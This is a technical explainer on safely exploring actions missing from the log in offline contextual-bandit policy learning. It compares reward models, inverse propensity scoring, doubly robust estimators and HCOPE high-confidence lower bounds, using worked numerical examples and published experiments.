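# Safe exploration of unseen actions in offline policy learning

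## Offline learning when some actions were never logged

Offline policy learning improves an automated decision rule using only records of past decisions. A music streaming service, for example, logs which song it offered to each listener and whether the listener played it. An engineer can use that log to estimate how a different rule would have performed, and to train a better one, before trying it on anyone. The same kind of problem arises in search, advertising and the choice of medical treatments.

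Offline learning becomes unreliable when the new rule can choose something that the old rule never chose. For example, a song released this morning has no plays or skips in the log, so any estimate of its appeal is an extrapolation. If that estimate is too high, a rule that offers the song widely can perform worse than the rule it replaced. Never offering the song avoids that risk, but then the next round of training has no data on it either. Safe exploration of unseen actions means offering such items some of the time while keeping the chance of a serious drop in performance small.

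Work on this problem grew out of two separate literatures. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced HCOPE, which uses data from one decision rule to compute a lower bound on the true performance of another that holds with a chosen probability. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argued for user exploration, which means recommending things outside a person's known interests because the person may enjoy them, and not only because the system needs the data. Its methods did not guarantee a minimum level of performance. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ideas in two methods. Safe OPG (Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient) trains a rule while checking an HCOPE bound against a required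 minimum. DEPSUE deploys a few rules in turn and loosens the check when earlier ones have performed well above that minimum.

### The decision problem

In a contextual bandit, each decision has a single step. The system observes a context x, such as a listener's age and listening history. It picks one action a, here a song, from a finite set and receives a reward r, which might be 1 if the listener plays the song and 0 otherwise. The next decision starts afresh with a new context. A policy π gives every action a probability π(a|x) in every context. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several.

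The logging policy, π0, is the policy the service was running when it gathered its data. The data consist of n records, each with a context, the chosen action and the resulting reward. No record shows how the listener would have responded to a different song.

The policy value V(π) is the expected reward per decision under π, averaged over contexts, the policy's random choices and the randomness in rewards. For the logging policy π0, the average reward in the log is a good estimate. Analysts usually estimate the value of any other policy by reweighting the log. They multiply each logged reward by an importance weight, π(a|x)/π0(a|x), and take the average. A weight of 3 means the new policy would choose that action in that context three times as often as the logging policy did, so the reward counts three times.

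Reweighting works only for actions in the support of the logging policy π0, meaning those it chooses with positive probability in the given context. Actions outside the support have no logged rewards to reweight.

The last basic quantity is the exploration share N(π), the fraction of decisions in which π picks an action that π0 never picks in any context. Kiyohara and colleagues call it novelty. Chen and colleagues use "novelty" for how unpopular the recommended items are across all users, so the two papers' novelty figures are not comparable.

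### Missing in some contexts, or missing everywhere

Suppose the logging policy π0 offers a certain jazz record only to people who already listen to jazz. Its probability is zero for everyone else, so the log holds no evidence of how they would have responded. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies this situation, which it calls deficient support. The log still contains rewards from jazz listeners, and we can try to use a model to extend them to other people. This morning's release, however, is an unseen action, meaning that its probability under π0 is zero in every context and the log contains no reward for it.

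In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) define an action as deficient if π0(a|x) = 0 for at least one context x, and as new if π0(a|x) = 0 for every context. Every new action is therefore also deficient, but they argue that existing methods for deficient actions cannot handle new ones. An unseen action need not be a recent release, and can instead be a new combination of features already in the log. Their example is a film thumbnail that shows a man and a woman, with a large title at the bottom, when the log contains thumbnails with each of those features but none that combines them.

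The reason an action is missing from the log can also matter. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a logging policy is likely to put zero probability on actions with low reward, since that spares users a bad experience. An action's absence in some contexts is therefore weak evidence that it is a poor choice in those contexts. If a song was added after the log closed, its absence is not evidence about its quality.

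Sachdeva and colleagues measure how far a policy departs from the log by its support divergence, the share of decisions in which it picks an action outside the logging policy's support for that context. The exploration share counts only actions missing in every context, so it can never exceed the support divergence. A policy that offers the jazz record to all listeners has an exploration share of zero but still depends heavily on guesswork.

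*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes new actions and fully deterministic logging policies as realistic cases in which existing methods "simply cannot evaluate and choose" the actions that lack data.

### Reasons to try an unseen action

The most obvious reason to try unseen actions is that one of them may be better than everything in the log. Providers of new items also have a claim to some exposure, and each trial adds a record that later training can use. These reasons are hard to separate in a recommender system. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, describe the feedback loop behind them, in which the system learns from people's responses to items it chose to show, so popular items gather more data and more exposure while new uploads get neither.

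Wang and colleagues, at Google, tried to break the feedback loop on a platform with billions of users. They reserved one recommendation slot for items that were recent or had few positive interactions, left the other slots unchanged, and compared this with the ordinary system for a month. They split both users and items into separate groups, because otherwise an item that gained an audience in the treatment group could also have appeared in the control group and distorted the comparison. With the reserved slot, 7.2% more items received over 1,000 impressions a day. More items also went on to attract users after leaving the slot, which suggests that the ordinary system had failed to recommend some items people wanted. Time spent on content from small providers rose by 5.5% and providers uploaded more, but total time on the platform fell by 0.12%.

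That loss is small, but it comes from using only one slot among several, and a model had already picked out the most promising of the fresh items. A system that makes a single choice per decision has less to offset a bad one. The same caution applies to *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, a behavioural study with over 600 people. It found that users respond non-linearly to exploration, and that mixing some exploration into a set of recommendations has little effect on short-term satisfaction.

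Evidence that users themselves benefit is more mixed. Chen and colleagues ran live tests of several methods. Entropy regularisation, which makes a policy choose more randomly, made recommendations more diverse and less concentrated on popular items, but it did not significantly raise users' enjoyment. Another method gave extra credit in training for items that were both outside a user's known interests and well received, and it did raise enjoyment. When the researchers also marked such discoveries in the user history given to the model, more casual users became core users. However, the candidates in these tests came from the 10 million most popular items of the previous 48 hours, so the results are only indirect evidence about items with no record.

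Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative engagement and fail to capture its long-term benefits. V(π) also misses these benefits, because it counts the immediate reward from a decision but not the later value of the data that decision produces. Maximizing policy value alone would therefore give little reason to try an unseen action unless its predicted reward was high. For this reason, Kiyohara and colleagues treat the exploration share as a second objective alongside policy value, and they expect the two to conflict.

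### Why not simply learn online?

An online learner chooses actions, observes rewards and keeps updating its policy. Since it can try unseen actions, it will eventually find the good ones. Kiyohara and colleagues give two reasons why organisations often cannot work this way. Early on, the learner may frequently choose bad actions because it has not yet learned to avoid them. Each update of a live policy also takes engineering work, which makes frequent updates impractical for many systems. Learning from logged data before switching to online learning reduces the number of live trials needed, but the first phase of live exploration can still be unsafe.

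The harm a bad action can do depends on the application. A poor song recommendation wastes a few seconds of a listener's time, but nobody would let a system learn the dose of an anaesthetic by trying doses freely. Thomas and colleagues list the automatic administration of propofol, an anaesthetic, among the applications held back by safety concerns, along with patient diagnosis, the control of neural prostheses, news recommendation and marketing.

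### The safety requirement

Kiyohara and colleagues require that

Pr( V(π) > C ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A violation occurs when a deployed policy's true value is below the safety threshold C, and δ is the largest probability of a violation that the operator accepts.

The probability in this formula is over the logged data. If we collected many logs of the same size under π0 and ran the whole training procedure on each, at most a fraction δ of those runs could end with a policy whose value is below C. Each trained policy has a definite value, which is either above C or not. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) attaches the guarantee to the learning algorithm and describes the sentence "a policy is safe" as "a statement about our belief concerning that policy". The paper's algorithm may also return no policy when the data do not support one.

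A procedure can therefore meet the requirement without exploring. If C is lower than V(π0), redeploying the logging policy always satisfies it.

The operator sets both numbers. Kiyohara and colleagues suggest V(π0) as a reasonable threshold, since a new policy should not be worse than the old one. In their experiments they use 95% of the logging policy's value, which they estimate from the average logged reward. This lower threshold allows small losses from trying unseen actions, whereas with C at V(π0), better choices elsewhere must make up for any such loss.

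They do not state a number for δ. Thomas and colleagues report 95% lower bounds for HCOPE, which corresponds to δ = 0.05. At that level, a team that trains and deploys a new policy every month accepts up to one violation in twenty months on average. That rate may be acceptable for recommending songs, but it would be hard to defend for dosing anaesthetics. Lowering δ makes violations rarer but increases the data a procedure needs to approve a change.

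The requirement also misses much that matters for safety, mainly because V(π) is an average. Suppose all listeners respond equally well to the logging policy, and a new policy serves 96% of them just as well but the other 4% so badly that they never play anything. Its value is 96% of V(π0), so it passes a threshold of 95%. A policy can therefore serve an individual user or a whole group badly without violating the requirement. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a policy that falls just short of C and one that falls far below it. Harm other than low reward, such as a drug's side effects, needs its own limit.

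Finally, the guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate when the environment changes, and note that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason. The assumption is especially doubtful here because the catalogue keeps changing as new songs arrive, and a popular release may alter how people respond to older songs.

### A ten-action example

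To see how these quantities relate, suppose a service chooses among ten actions and has a log of 10,000 decisions. Rewards are 0 or 1, and for simplicity, each action's mean reward is the same in every context.

| Actions | In the log? | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best logged action | Yes | 0.3 |
| Six middling actions | Yes | 0.2 each |
| Worst logged action | Yes | 0.1 |
| Two unseen actions | No | Unknown, between 0 and 1 |

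The service accepts δ = 0.05 and sets C at 95% of the logging policy's value. If the logging policy chooses evenly among the eight logged actions, each action has about 1,250 records and the policy's value is (0.3 + 6 × 0.2 + 0.1)/8 = 0.2, so C is 0.19. If the logging policy almost always chooses the best action, its value is close to 0.3 and C is close to 0.285, but the other seven actions share a small number of records.

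A new policy that picks the best logged action 90% of the time and each unseen action 5% of the time has an exploration share of 0.1. Under the evenly spread logging policy, records of the best action get an importance weight of 0.9/0.125 = 7.2, and records of the other seven logged actions get a weight of 0. The unseen actions have no records to weight. The new policy's true value is 0.27 plus a tenth of the unseen actions' average reward, so it lies between 0.27 and 0.37.

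The new policy meets a safety threshold of 0.19 even if both unseen actions earn no reward. It meets a threshold of 0.285 only if their average reward is above 0.15, and the log contains no evidence about whether it is.

Even the easy case is harder than this arithmetic suggests, because the service does not know the true means. For the best action, it has about 375 rewards in 1,250 records, which gives an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.013. Before deploying the new policy, the service needs a lower bound above C, computed from records like these.

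## Why reward predictions and importance weights mislead about unseen actions

A lower bound on a policy's value starts from an estimate of that value, which analysts usually get by predicting rewards with a model, reweighting logged rewards, or combining the two. All three methods can work well for actions with many records, but each fails in a different way for actions with none.

We can compare them in the ten-action example, using the evenly spread logging policy, which has a value of 0.2 and a safety threshold of 0.19. Suppose both unseen actions earn 0.1 on average, the same as the worst logged action, but the service doesn't know this.

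### Predicting the missing rewards

The direct method fits a reward model q̂(x, a), which predicts the reward of action a in context x. It then averages the predictions over the actions that the new policy would choose:

V̂_DM(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a).

A model trained on song identifiers alone learns nothing about a song missing from the log. To make useful predictions about a new song, it needs features such as genre and singer, and its predictions rely on the assumption that these features affect the reward for new songs as they did for old ones. This approach can fail badly. Kishimoto and colleagues tested it on KuaiRec, a video-app dataset that includes the reward for nearly every pair of user and video. A regression on video tags and categories was no better than random choice at picking among the new videos.

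The errors can also consistently favor unseen actions. In a simulated film recommender, Kiyohara and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model rated unseen films about as highly as logged ones, even when the logging policy was near-optimal and the unseen films were worse. They attribute this to skew in the logged data, which contains few examples of failure because a good policy mostly shows people films they like.

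Suppose the model in the ten-action example predicts a slightly too high reward of 0.35 for the best logged action and 0.4 for each unseen action. Its predictions for the other logged actions are correct. A policy trained to maximise predicted reward will then choose only unseen actions. Its predicted value is 0.4, but its true value is 0.1, half that of the logging policy.

Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter. If ten unseen actions all earn 0.2, and a model is equally likely to predict 0.1 too much or too little for each, independently, its average error is zero. But at least one prediction will be too high in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so a policy that picks the highest prediction almost always has a predicted value of 0.3 and a true value of 0.2. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) call this tendency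 of optimisation to exploit prediction errors the "winner's curse", and note that it arises even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

A model with low average error can still badly overestimate the outcome of the action it recommends, and data splitting may not reveal the mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a single treatment that can take any intensity from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line, peaks close to the maximum intensity, and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all intensities, fits a straight line. If the peak is at 0.99, the line's mean squared error is only about 0.3% of the squared peak outcome. Yet the line recommends the maximum intensity, where it predicts 99.5% of the peak outcome and the true outcome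 is zero. A second line fitted to separate data would be the same, so it would not reveal the error.

They also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, with no assignment able to do better than a random one. Model-based evaluation still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimised a decision using an estimated model, 53 also evaluated the result with a model. Bastani and colleagues regard importance weighting on held-out data as the gold standard when the logging probabilities are known, but it requires records of the actions being evaluated.

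### Making the reward model conservative

A natural repair is to make the model pessimistic about actions it knows little about. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the best-known version, CQL, for problems with sequences of decisions. It lowers predictions for actions outside the data while keeping them high for actions in the data. Kiyohara and colleagues adapt it to single decisions by choosing the model that minimises

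(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))² + α (1/n) Σᵢ [q̂(xᵢ, a′ᵢ) − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)],

where each a′ᵢ is an action drawn at random from the whole catalogue. The squared term rewards accuracy. The other term pushes down predictions for random actions and pushes up predictions for logged ones, with a strength α that they set to 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range.

We can work out the effect when the model is free to fit each action separately and context does not matter. Write q(a) for an action's true mean reward and u for one divided by the number of actions. For a logged action, the minimum is at

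q̂(a) = q(a) + (α/2)(1 − u/π0(a)).

If the catalogue held only the eight logged actions, u and π0(a) would both be 1/8, and the predictions would be correct. Adding two unseen actions lowers u to 0.1. With α = 2, this makes the prediction for every logged action 0.2 too high, while predictions for the unseen actions fall to the lowest value the model can produce. The logging policy's predicted value is 0.4, twice its true value.

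So this "conservative" model overestimates the rewards of logged actions because the catalogue contains actions that the log does not. The original CQL paper proved that the method can give a lower bound on a policy's value, but it drew the penalised actions from the policy under evaluation. Kiyohara and colleagues draw them uniformly because sampling from the policy takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large.

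Overestimating every logged action by the same amount does not change their ranking. The damage is greater when the logging policy is both poor and peaked. If it picks the worst action 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time, the formula gives the worst action a prediction of 0.99 and every other logged action a prediction below zero. A policy trained on these predictions would copy the logging policy's mistake. Kiyohara and colleagues use cross-entropy, a loss suited to yes-or-no rewards, instead of squared error, which shrinks the distortions but does not reverse them. In their simulations with poor logging policies, CQL still underestimated unseen films, and the policies trained with it often fell below the safety threshold.

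Evidence from sequential problems is mixed. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL did worse on two simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random data grew. In a test in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), CQL stayed near 92% of optimal performance however random the logging policy became. But randomness in that test also widened the data's coverage, so a worse logging policy left more evidence about alternatives. This benefit doesn't extend to unseen actions, because randomness among logged actions provides no evidence about them.

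### Reweighting the log

Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, is the standard name for estimating a policy's value with importance weights:

V̂_IPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

It needs no reward model, and it is unbiased if the logging policy could have chosen everything the new policy chooses. Otherwise the estimate is wrong, on average, by

−E_x [ Σ π(a|x) q(x, a) ], summed over actions with π0(a|x) = 0.

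This is the same as giving those actions a reward of zero. A policy that uses only unseen actions gets an estimate of 0 whether they earn 0.1 or 0.9. Maximising the IPS estimate therefore does not push a policy towards unseen actions, and in experiments by Kishimoto and colleagues, policies trained this way never chose a new action.

Zero is a cautious guess for an unseen action's reward only if rewards cannot be negative. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the ten-action example, the service itself doesn't change, but the best logged action now earns −0.7. IPS still assigns 0 to the unseen actions, so a policy that chooses only unseen actions looks best. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in a credit-card dataset from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the policies trained with IPS became much worse.

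Collecting more logged data does not remove the error, and the variance of the estimates does not reveal it. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* increased the share of new actions from 0 to 80%. The bias of IPS grew, but its variance fell because fewer actions had weights, so its total squared error rose only slowly.

### Combining the two

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought a combined estimator to contextual bandits. It starts from the direct method and uses weighted records to correct the model's errors:

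V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)] (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }.

A "doubly robust" estimate is so named because it is accurate if either the reward model or the model of the logging policy is good. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the weighted predictions, averaged over the logging policy's choices, equal the new policy's average prediction, so the reward model's errors cancel. That equality fails for an unseen action because the weighted average includes no record of it, so the reward model's prediction goes uncorrected even if the analyst knows the logging policy exactly.

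For the earlier policy, which picks the best logged action 90% of the time and the unseen actions 10% of the time, the direct method estimates a value of 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.355. The correction subtracts 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which leaves 0.31. The true value is 0.28, and the remaining error of 0.03 comes entirely from the unseen actions.

| Policy | True value | Direct method | Direct method, CQL-style model | IPS | Doubly robust |
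|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best logged action only | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% best logged, 10% unseen | 0.28 | 0.355 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Unseen actions only | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

These values are averages over many logs, with the CQL-style predictions for unseen actions set to 0. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator rank the only unsafe policy first. IPS and the CQL-style model rank it last, but would do so even if the unseen actions were the best in the catalogue.

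### Can an estimator catch an unsafe policy?

An organisation might plan to screen out badly trained policies before deployment. Kiyohara and colleagues tested this in their film simulation, which had 800 logged films and 200 unseen ones. They used seven logging policies, from worse than random to near-optimal. For each, they trained 30 policies with the ordinary reward model and 30 with the CQL-style model, giving 210 of each type. They then estimated each policy's value from 50,000 separate records collected by the logging policy, and approved it if the estimate exceeded the logging policy's average reward. They also knew each policy's true value from the simulation.

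| Estimator | Ordinary model: unsafe policies approved | Ordinary model: better policies rejected | CQL-style model: unsafe policies approved | CQL-style model: better policies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 72% | 19% | 47% | 21% |
| IPS | 10% | 78% | 32% | 42% |

In this test, a policy is unsafe if it is no better than the logging policy. This is stricter than the 95% threshold, so a policy with 97% of the logging policy's value counts as unsafe here but would not violate the threshold.

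The direct method approved every unsafe policy. Training had selected these policies for high predicted reward, so a check based on predicted reward was unlikely to reject them. The doubly robust estimator did better but still approved about half or more of the unsafe policies. Among policies trained with the ordinary model, IPS approved the fewest unsafe ones, but it also rejected most of the good ones. Kiyohara and colleagues attribute this to its high variance and its inability to estimate rewards for unseen films. The screening rule made these problems worse because it compared two estimates without allowing a margin for error.

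The error labels in the original table appear to be reversed. The null hypothesis is that the new policy's value equals the logging policy's, so approving a policy that is no better is a Type I error, but the table lists those approvals under Type II. The paper's text supports the description in words used here, because it interprets the direct method's "Type II" rate of 1.000 to mean that the method detected no unsafe policies. The discussion of the doubly robust estimator then uses the opposite label.

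### Three earlier responses to missing support

In 2020, Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to learn from a log with deficient support. All three also apply to unseen actions.

Action restriction sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities, which rules out exploration. It also did poorly in experiments on image-classification and credit-card data, probably because it removed many of the best actions.

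Reward extrapolation fills in a reward for each unsupported action. The conservative version uses the lowest possible reward, and is identical to IPS when that reward is zero. It allows unseen actions, but a learner that maximises reward will avoid them whenever a logged action earns more than the minimum, so in practice it also rules out exploration. The regression version uses a model's prediction, as the doubly robust estimator does. This permits exploration but offers no protection when the model is wrong. The policies that depended on the reward model got substantially worse as the researchers withheld more input features from it.

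Policy restriction limits the support divergence to a chosen maximum κ. The log alone is enough to check this, because the expected average importance weight is one minus the support divergence, or 0.9 for the policy with 10% unseen actions. Withholding features had no effect on this method because it uses no reward model. Sachdeva and colleagues recommended the method for practical use.

Policy restriction allows some exploration, but it cannot distinguish promising unseen actions from bad ones. To enforce the limit, the training procedure subtracts a constant k from every logged reward, which is equivalent to giving every unsupported action a reward of k. The operator also has to choose κ, and the method does not show whether a given κ keeps the policy's value above a safety threshold.

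## Computing a lower confidence bound on a new policy's value

Inverse propensity scoring gives every unseen action a reward of zero. If rewards can't be negative, zero never overstates an action's value, so it is a good starting point for a lower bound even though it is a poor estimate. The estimate still needs a margin for sampling error, which the screening test on simulated films lacked. HCOPE adds this margin to produce a lower confidence bound, a number computed from the log that is below V(π) with probability at least 1 − δ.

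### The bound, step by step

Thomas and colleagues designed HCOPE for sequences of decisions, and Kiyohara and colleagues apply it to single decisions. For each record, clip the importance weight wᵢ at a threshold τ and multiply by the reward:

zᵢ = min{wᵢ, τ} rᵢ.

Then take the average of these values, z̄, and subtract two terms:

V̂₋(π) = z̄ − √(2 ln(2/δ) s²/n) − 7 τ r_max ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

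Here s² is the sample variance of the zᵢ, and r_max is the largest possible reward.

The subtracted terms come from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009. It bounds how far the average of n independent values, each between 0 and a known maximum, is likely to exceed their true mean. The variance term accounts for ordinary sampling noise. The range term accounts for the possibility that a sample may miss the rare large values and so understate the variance. Quadrupling the data halves the variance term and reduces the range term to a quarter. At δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69.

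The whole argument is a chain of three inequalities:

V(π) ≥ E[w r] ≥ E[z] ≥ V̂₋(π).

If rewards are non-negative, V(π) ≥ E[w r], even when π uses unseen actions. E[w r] ≥ E[z] also holds, because clipping lowers some values and never raises any. For example, if τ is 20, a rewarded record with a weight of 80 counts as 20, while a record with a weight of 5 keeps its full value. Only E[z] ≥ V̂₋(π) depends on the sample, and it fails with probability at most δ.

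Thomas and colleagues clip the product of weight and reward, whereas Kiyohara and colleagues clip the weight alone. When rewards are 0 or 1, the two methods give the same result. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) show that for graded rewards, clipping the product is better for a closely related bound. A weight of 30 on a reward of 0.1 gives a product of only 3, so there is little reason to clip it.

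### Choosing the clipping threshold

A low τ leaves out reward that the new policy would earn, and a high τ increases the range term. The ten-action example shows both effects. Suppose the logging policy chooses each of the eight logged actions equally often, and the new policy always picks the best of them. Every record of that action then has a weight of 8. The lower bound is about 0.126 with τ = 4 and about 0.252 with τ = 8. Raising τ further doesn't change any record but still increases the range term, so the bound falls to 0.173 at τ = 100.

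The inequality holds for a τ chosen without looking at the records used to compute the bound. An analyst who tries many thresholds on the same records and keeps the highest bound will tend to pick a threshold for which the sample happened to look good, and the probability of error can then exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore use 1/20 of the records to choose τ and the other 19/20 to compute the bound. For each candidate τ, they use the mean and variance from the smaller part to predict the bound on the larger part. They describe the scheme as ad hoc, though the 1/20 share worked well in their preliminary experiments. Kiyohara and colleagues write their formula as a maximum over τ, which would invalidate the guarantee if someone applied it to a single dataset, but their procedure uses the same split.

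### Unseen actions and negative rewards

The IPS estimate's expected value, E[w r], equals V(π) minus the expected reward from actions outside the logging policy's support. If rewards are nonnegative, E[w r] therefore can't exceed V(π). Thomas and colleagues prove the same result for sequences of decisions in an appendix.

Without further assumptions, a safe lower bound must count the reward of an unseen action as zero, because the log contains no evidence that anyone would play an unseen song. The bound therefore falls as a policy explores more, however good the unseen actions are, which limits the share of exploration that can be approved.

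Negative rewards invalidate the bound, as they do the IPS estimate. If we again subtract 1 from every reward in the ten-action example, the threshold of 0.19 becomes −0.81. If both unseen actions then earn −0.9, a policy that chooses only them has a true value of −0.9. But every record has a weight of zero, so the average and the variance are both zero. With τ = 1, the formula gives a lower bound of about −0.001. This is above the threshold, so the service would wrongly approve the policy.

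Clipping also no longer gives a cautious estimate. A policy that always picks the worst logged action now has a value of −0.9, but clipping its weights from 8 to 4 raises the average to −0.45. Searching for the τ with the highest bound would then favour the smallest τ available.

The remedy is to add a constant to every reward before weighting, so that the lowest possible reward becomes zero, and then subtract the constant from the finished bound. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns for this reason in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The constant must be based on the lowest possible reward, which may be lower than any reward in the log. If a bad recommendation can lead to a refund, the calculation must assume that every recommendation of an unseen product leads to one.

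The same problem arises when a method minimises losses. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) uses losses between 0 and 1 and computes an upper bound on a policy's expected loss. Reweighting gives an action without data a loss of zero, the best possible score. The paper's method avoids this by assuming that the logging policy can choose every action in every context, so it does not apply to unseen actions.

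### Other conditions

HCOPE also needs the logging probabilities, and small errors in them can push the lower bound above the policy's true value. Suppose the true probability of the best action is 0.125, but the log lists it as 0.1. Its weight becomes 10 instead of 8, the average estimate rises to 0.375, and the lower bound is about 0.315, while the policy's true value is 0.3. Collecting more data would move the bound closer to 0.375, even further above the true value.

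The records must be independent. If fifty records come from the same listener and are positively correlated, they contain less information than fifty from different people, and the formula subtracts too little. Thomas and colleagues' theorem allows records from several logging policies, as long as each weight uses the probabilities of the policy that made that decision. The environment must also stay the same between logging and deployment, which is doubtful if the catalogue changes.

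Finally, the policy must not depend on the records used to test it. An engineer who trains and tests on the same log selects a policy partly because it happened to do well on that log. Choosing τ on the test records creates a similar problem. Kiyohara and colleagues split the data for this reason, but training against the bound requires looking at the test part many times.

### Clipping in practice

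Mountain car is a standard test problem in which a learner has to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Thomas and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of 20 decisions each under a mediocre policy and used them to bound the value of a better one on a scale from 0 to 1. Each run's weight is the product of 20 weights, one for each decision. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

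| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| HCOPE | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein without clipping | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The Hoeffding inequality uses only the average and the largest possible value, and subtracts from the average an amount proportional to that value divided by √n. Empirical Bernstein divides the largest possible value by n instead. This greatly improves the bound, but it is still negative and therefore useless, since the true value cannot be negative. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest value in the sample, here 316, rather than the largest possible one. It tends to be loose when there are no extreme values, and it requires all the data to come from a single logging policy.

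HCOPE adds clipping to the empirical Bernstein bound, so clipping accounts for the entire difference between their lower bounds, −129,703 and 0.154. The best clipping threshold was around 100. A single decision can't produce a weight as large as a product of 20 weights can, but it can still cause the same kind of problem. If a logging policy chose a song once in 100,000 decisions, that record has a weight of 100,000 under a new policy that always chooses the song.

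Even with clipping, proving a modest improvement can take a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also tested HCOPE on a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, built from real data. The logging policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per run of 20 decisions and the new policy about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. With 2 million runs, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just enough to show that the new policy was better. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Fewer than one in 200 decisions led to a click, so most runs had no clicks at all.

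### One policy, two logs

The logging policy can change the bound a great deal even when the new policy and its true value stay the same. For the policy that always picks the best logged action, again with 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, we can compare the evenly spread logging policy with a peaked one. The peaked policy picks the worst action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among all eight, so it picks the best action with probability 0.1/8 = 0.0125.

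| Quantity | Spread logging policy | Peaked logging policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected records of the best action | 1,250 | 125 |
| Weight on those records, and τ | 8 | 80 |
| Average of z | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Variance of z | 2.31 | 23.91 |
| Variance term | 0.041 | 0.133 |
| Range term | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| **Lower bound** | **0.252** | **0.098** |
| Safety threshold C | 0.190 | 0.1045 |

Under the spread logging policy, z is 8 with probability 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.0375 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 64 × 0.0375 − 0.3² = 2.31. Under the peaked policy, z is 80 with probability 0.00375 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 6,400 × 0.00375 − 0.3² = 23.91.

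With the spread log, the bound is well above the threshold, so the service can approve the new policy. The peaked logging policy has a value of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, which gives a threshold of 0.1045, but the bound from its log is lower than that. The service would therefore reject a policy nearly three times as good as the one it is running. The peaked policy chooses the best action a tenth as often as the spread one, and in this example the service needs about ten times as many records to get a similar bound. With 100,000 records from the peaked policy, the bound would be 0.251, almost the same as with 10,000 from the spread one.

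These figures use all 10,000 records and assume that the sample average and variance equal their expected values. Setting aside 1/20 of the records to choose τ lowers the bounds to about 0.250 and 0.091. Bounds computed from a real log would also vary by chance, especially in the peaked case, where the average comes from only about 37 rewarded records and has a standard error of about 0.05.

### Tighter bounds that are only approximate

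HCOPE makes almost no assumption about the distribution of weighted rewards, so its bound has to hold even for very unfavourable ones. A t-test assumes that the average of the weighted rewards is normally distributed, which is roughly true in large samples. At δ = 0.05, it subtracts only about 1.645 standard errors from the average. In the ten-action example, this gives lower bounds of 0.275 with the spread log and 0.220 with the peaked one.

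The bootstrap uses the data to estimate the distribution of the average. Thomas and colleagues draw 2,000 new samples from the records with replacement, compute the average of each, and use the spread of these averages to set the bound. Their version, BCa, corrects for bias and skew. It does not assume normality, but it does assume that the resampled averages vary as averages from fresh logs would.

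To see how often such bounds are wrong, the researchers drew samples from a skewed distribution whose long upper tail resembles that of weighted returns. They repeated this 100,000 times for each sample size between 20 and 2,000, and counted how often a 95% lower bound exceeded the true mean. HCOPE's bound never did, so it was far more conservative than necessary. The t-test's bound was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% in larger ones. A low error rate is expected with this kind of data, because a sample with an unusually high average usually contains several very large values, which also raise the estimated variance. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%, and was slightly higher than 5% in the longer version of the experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015).

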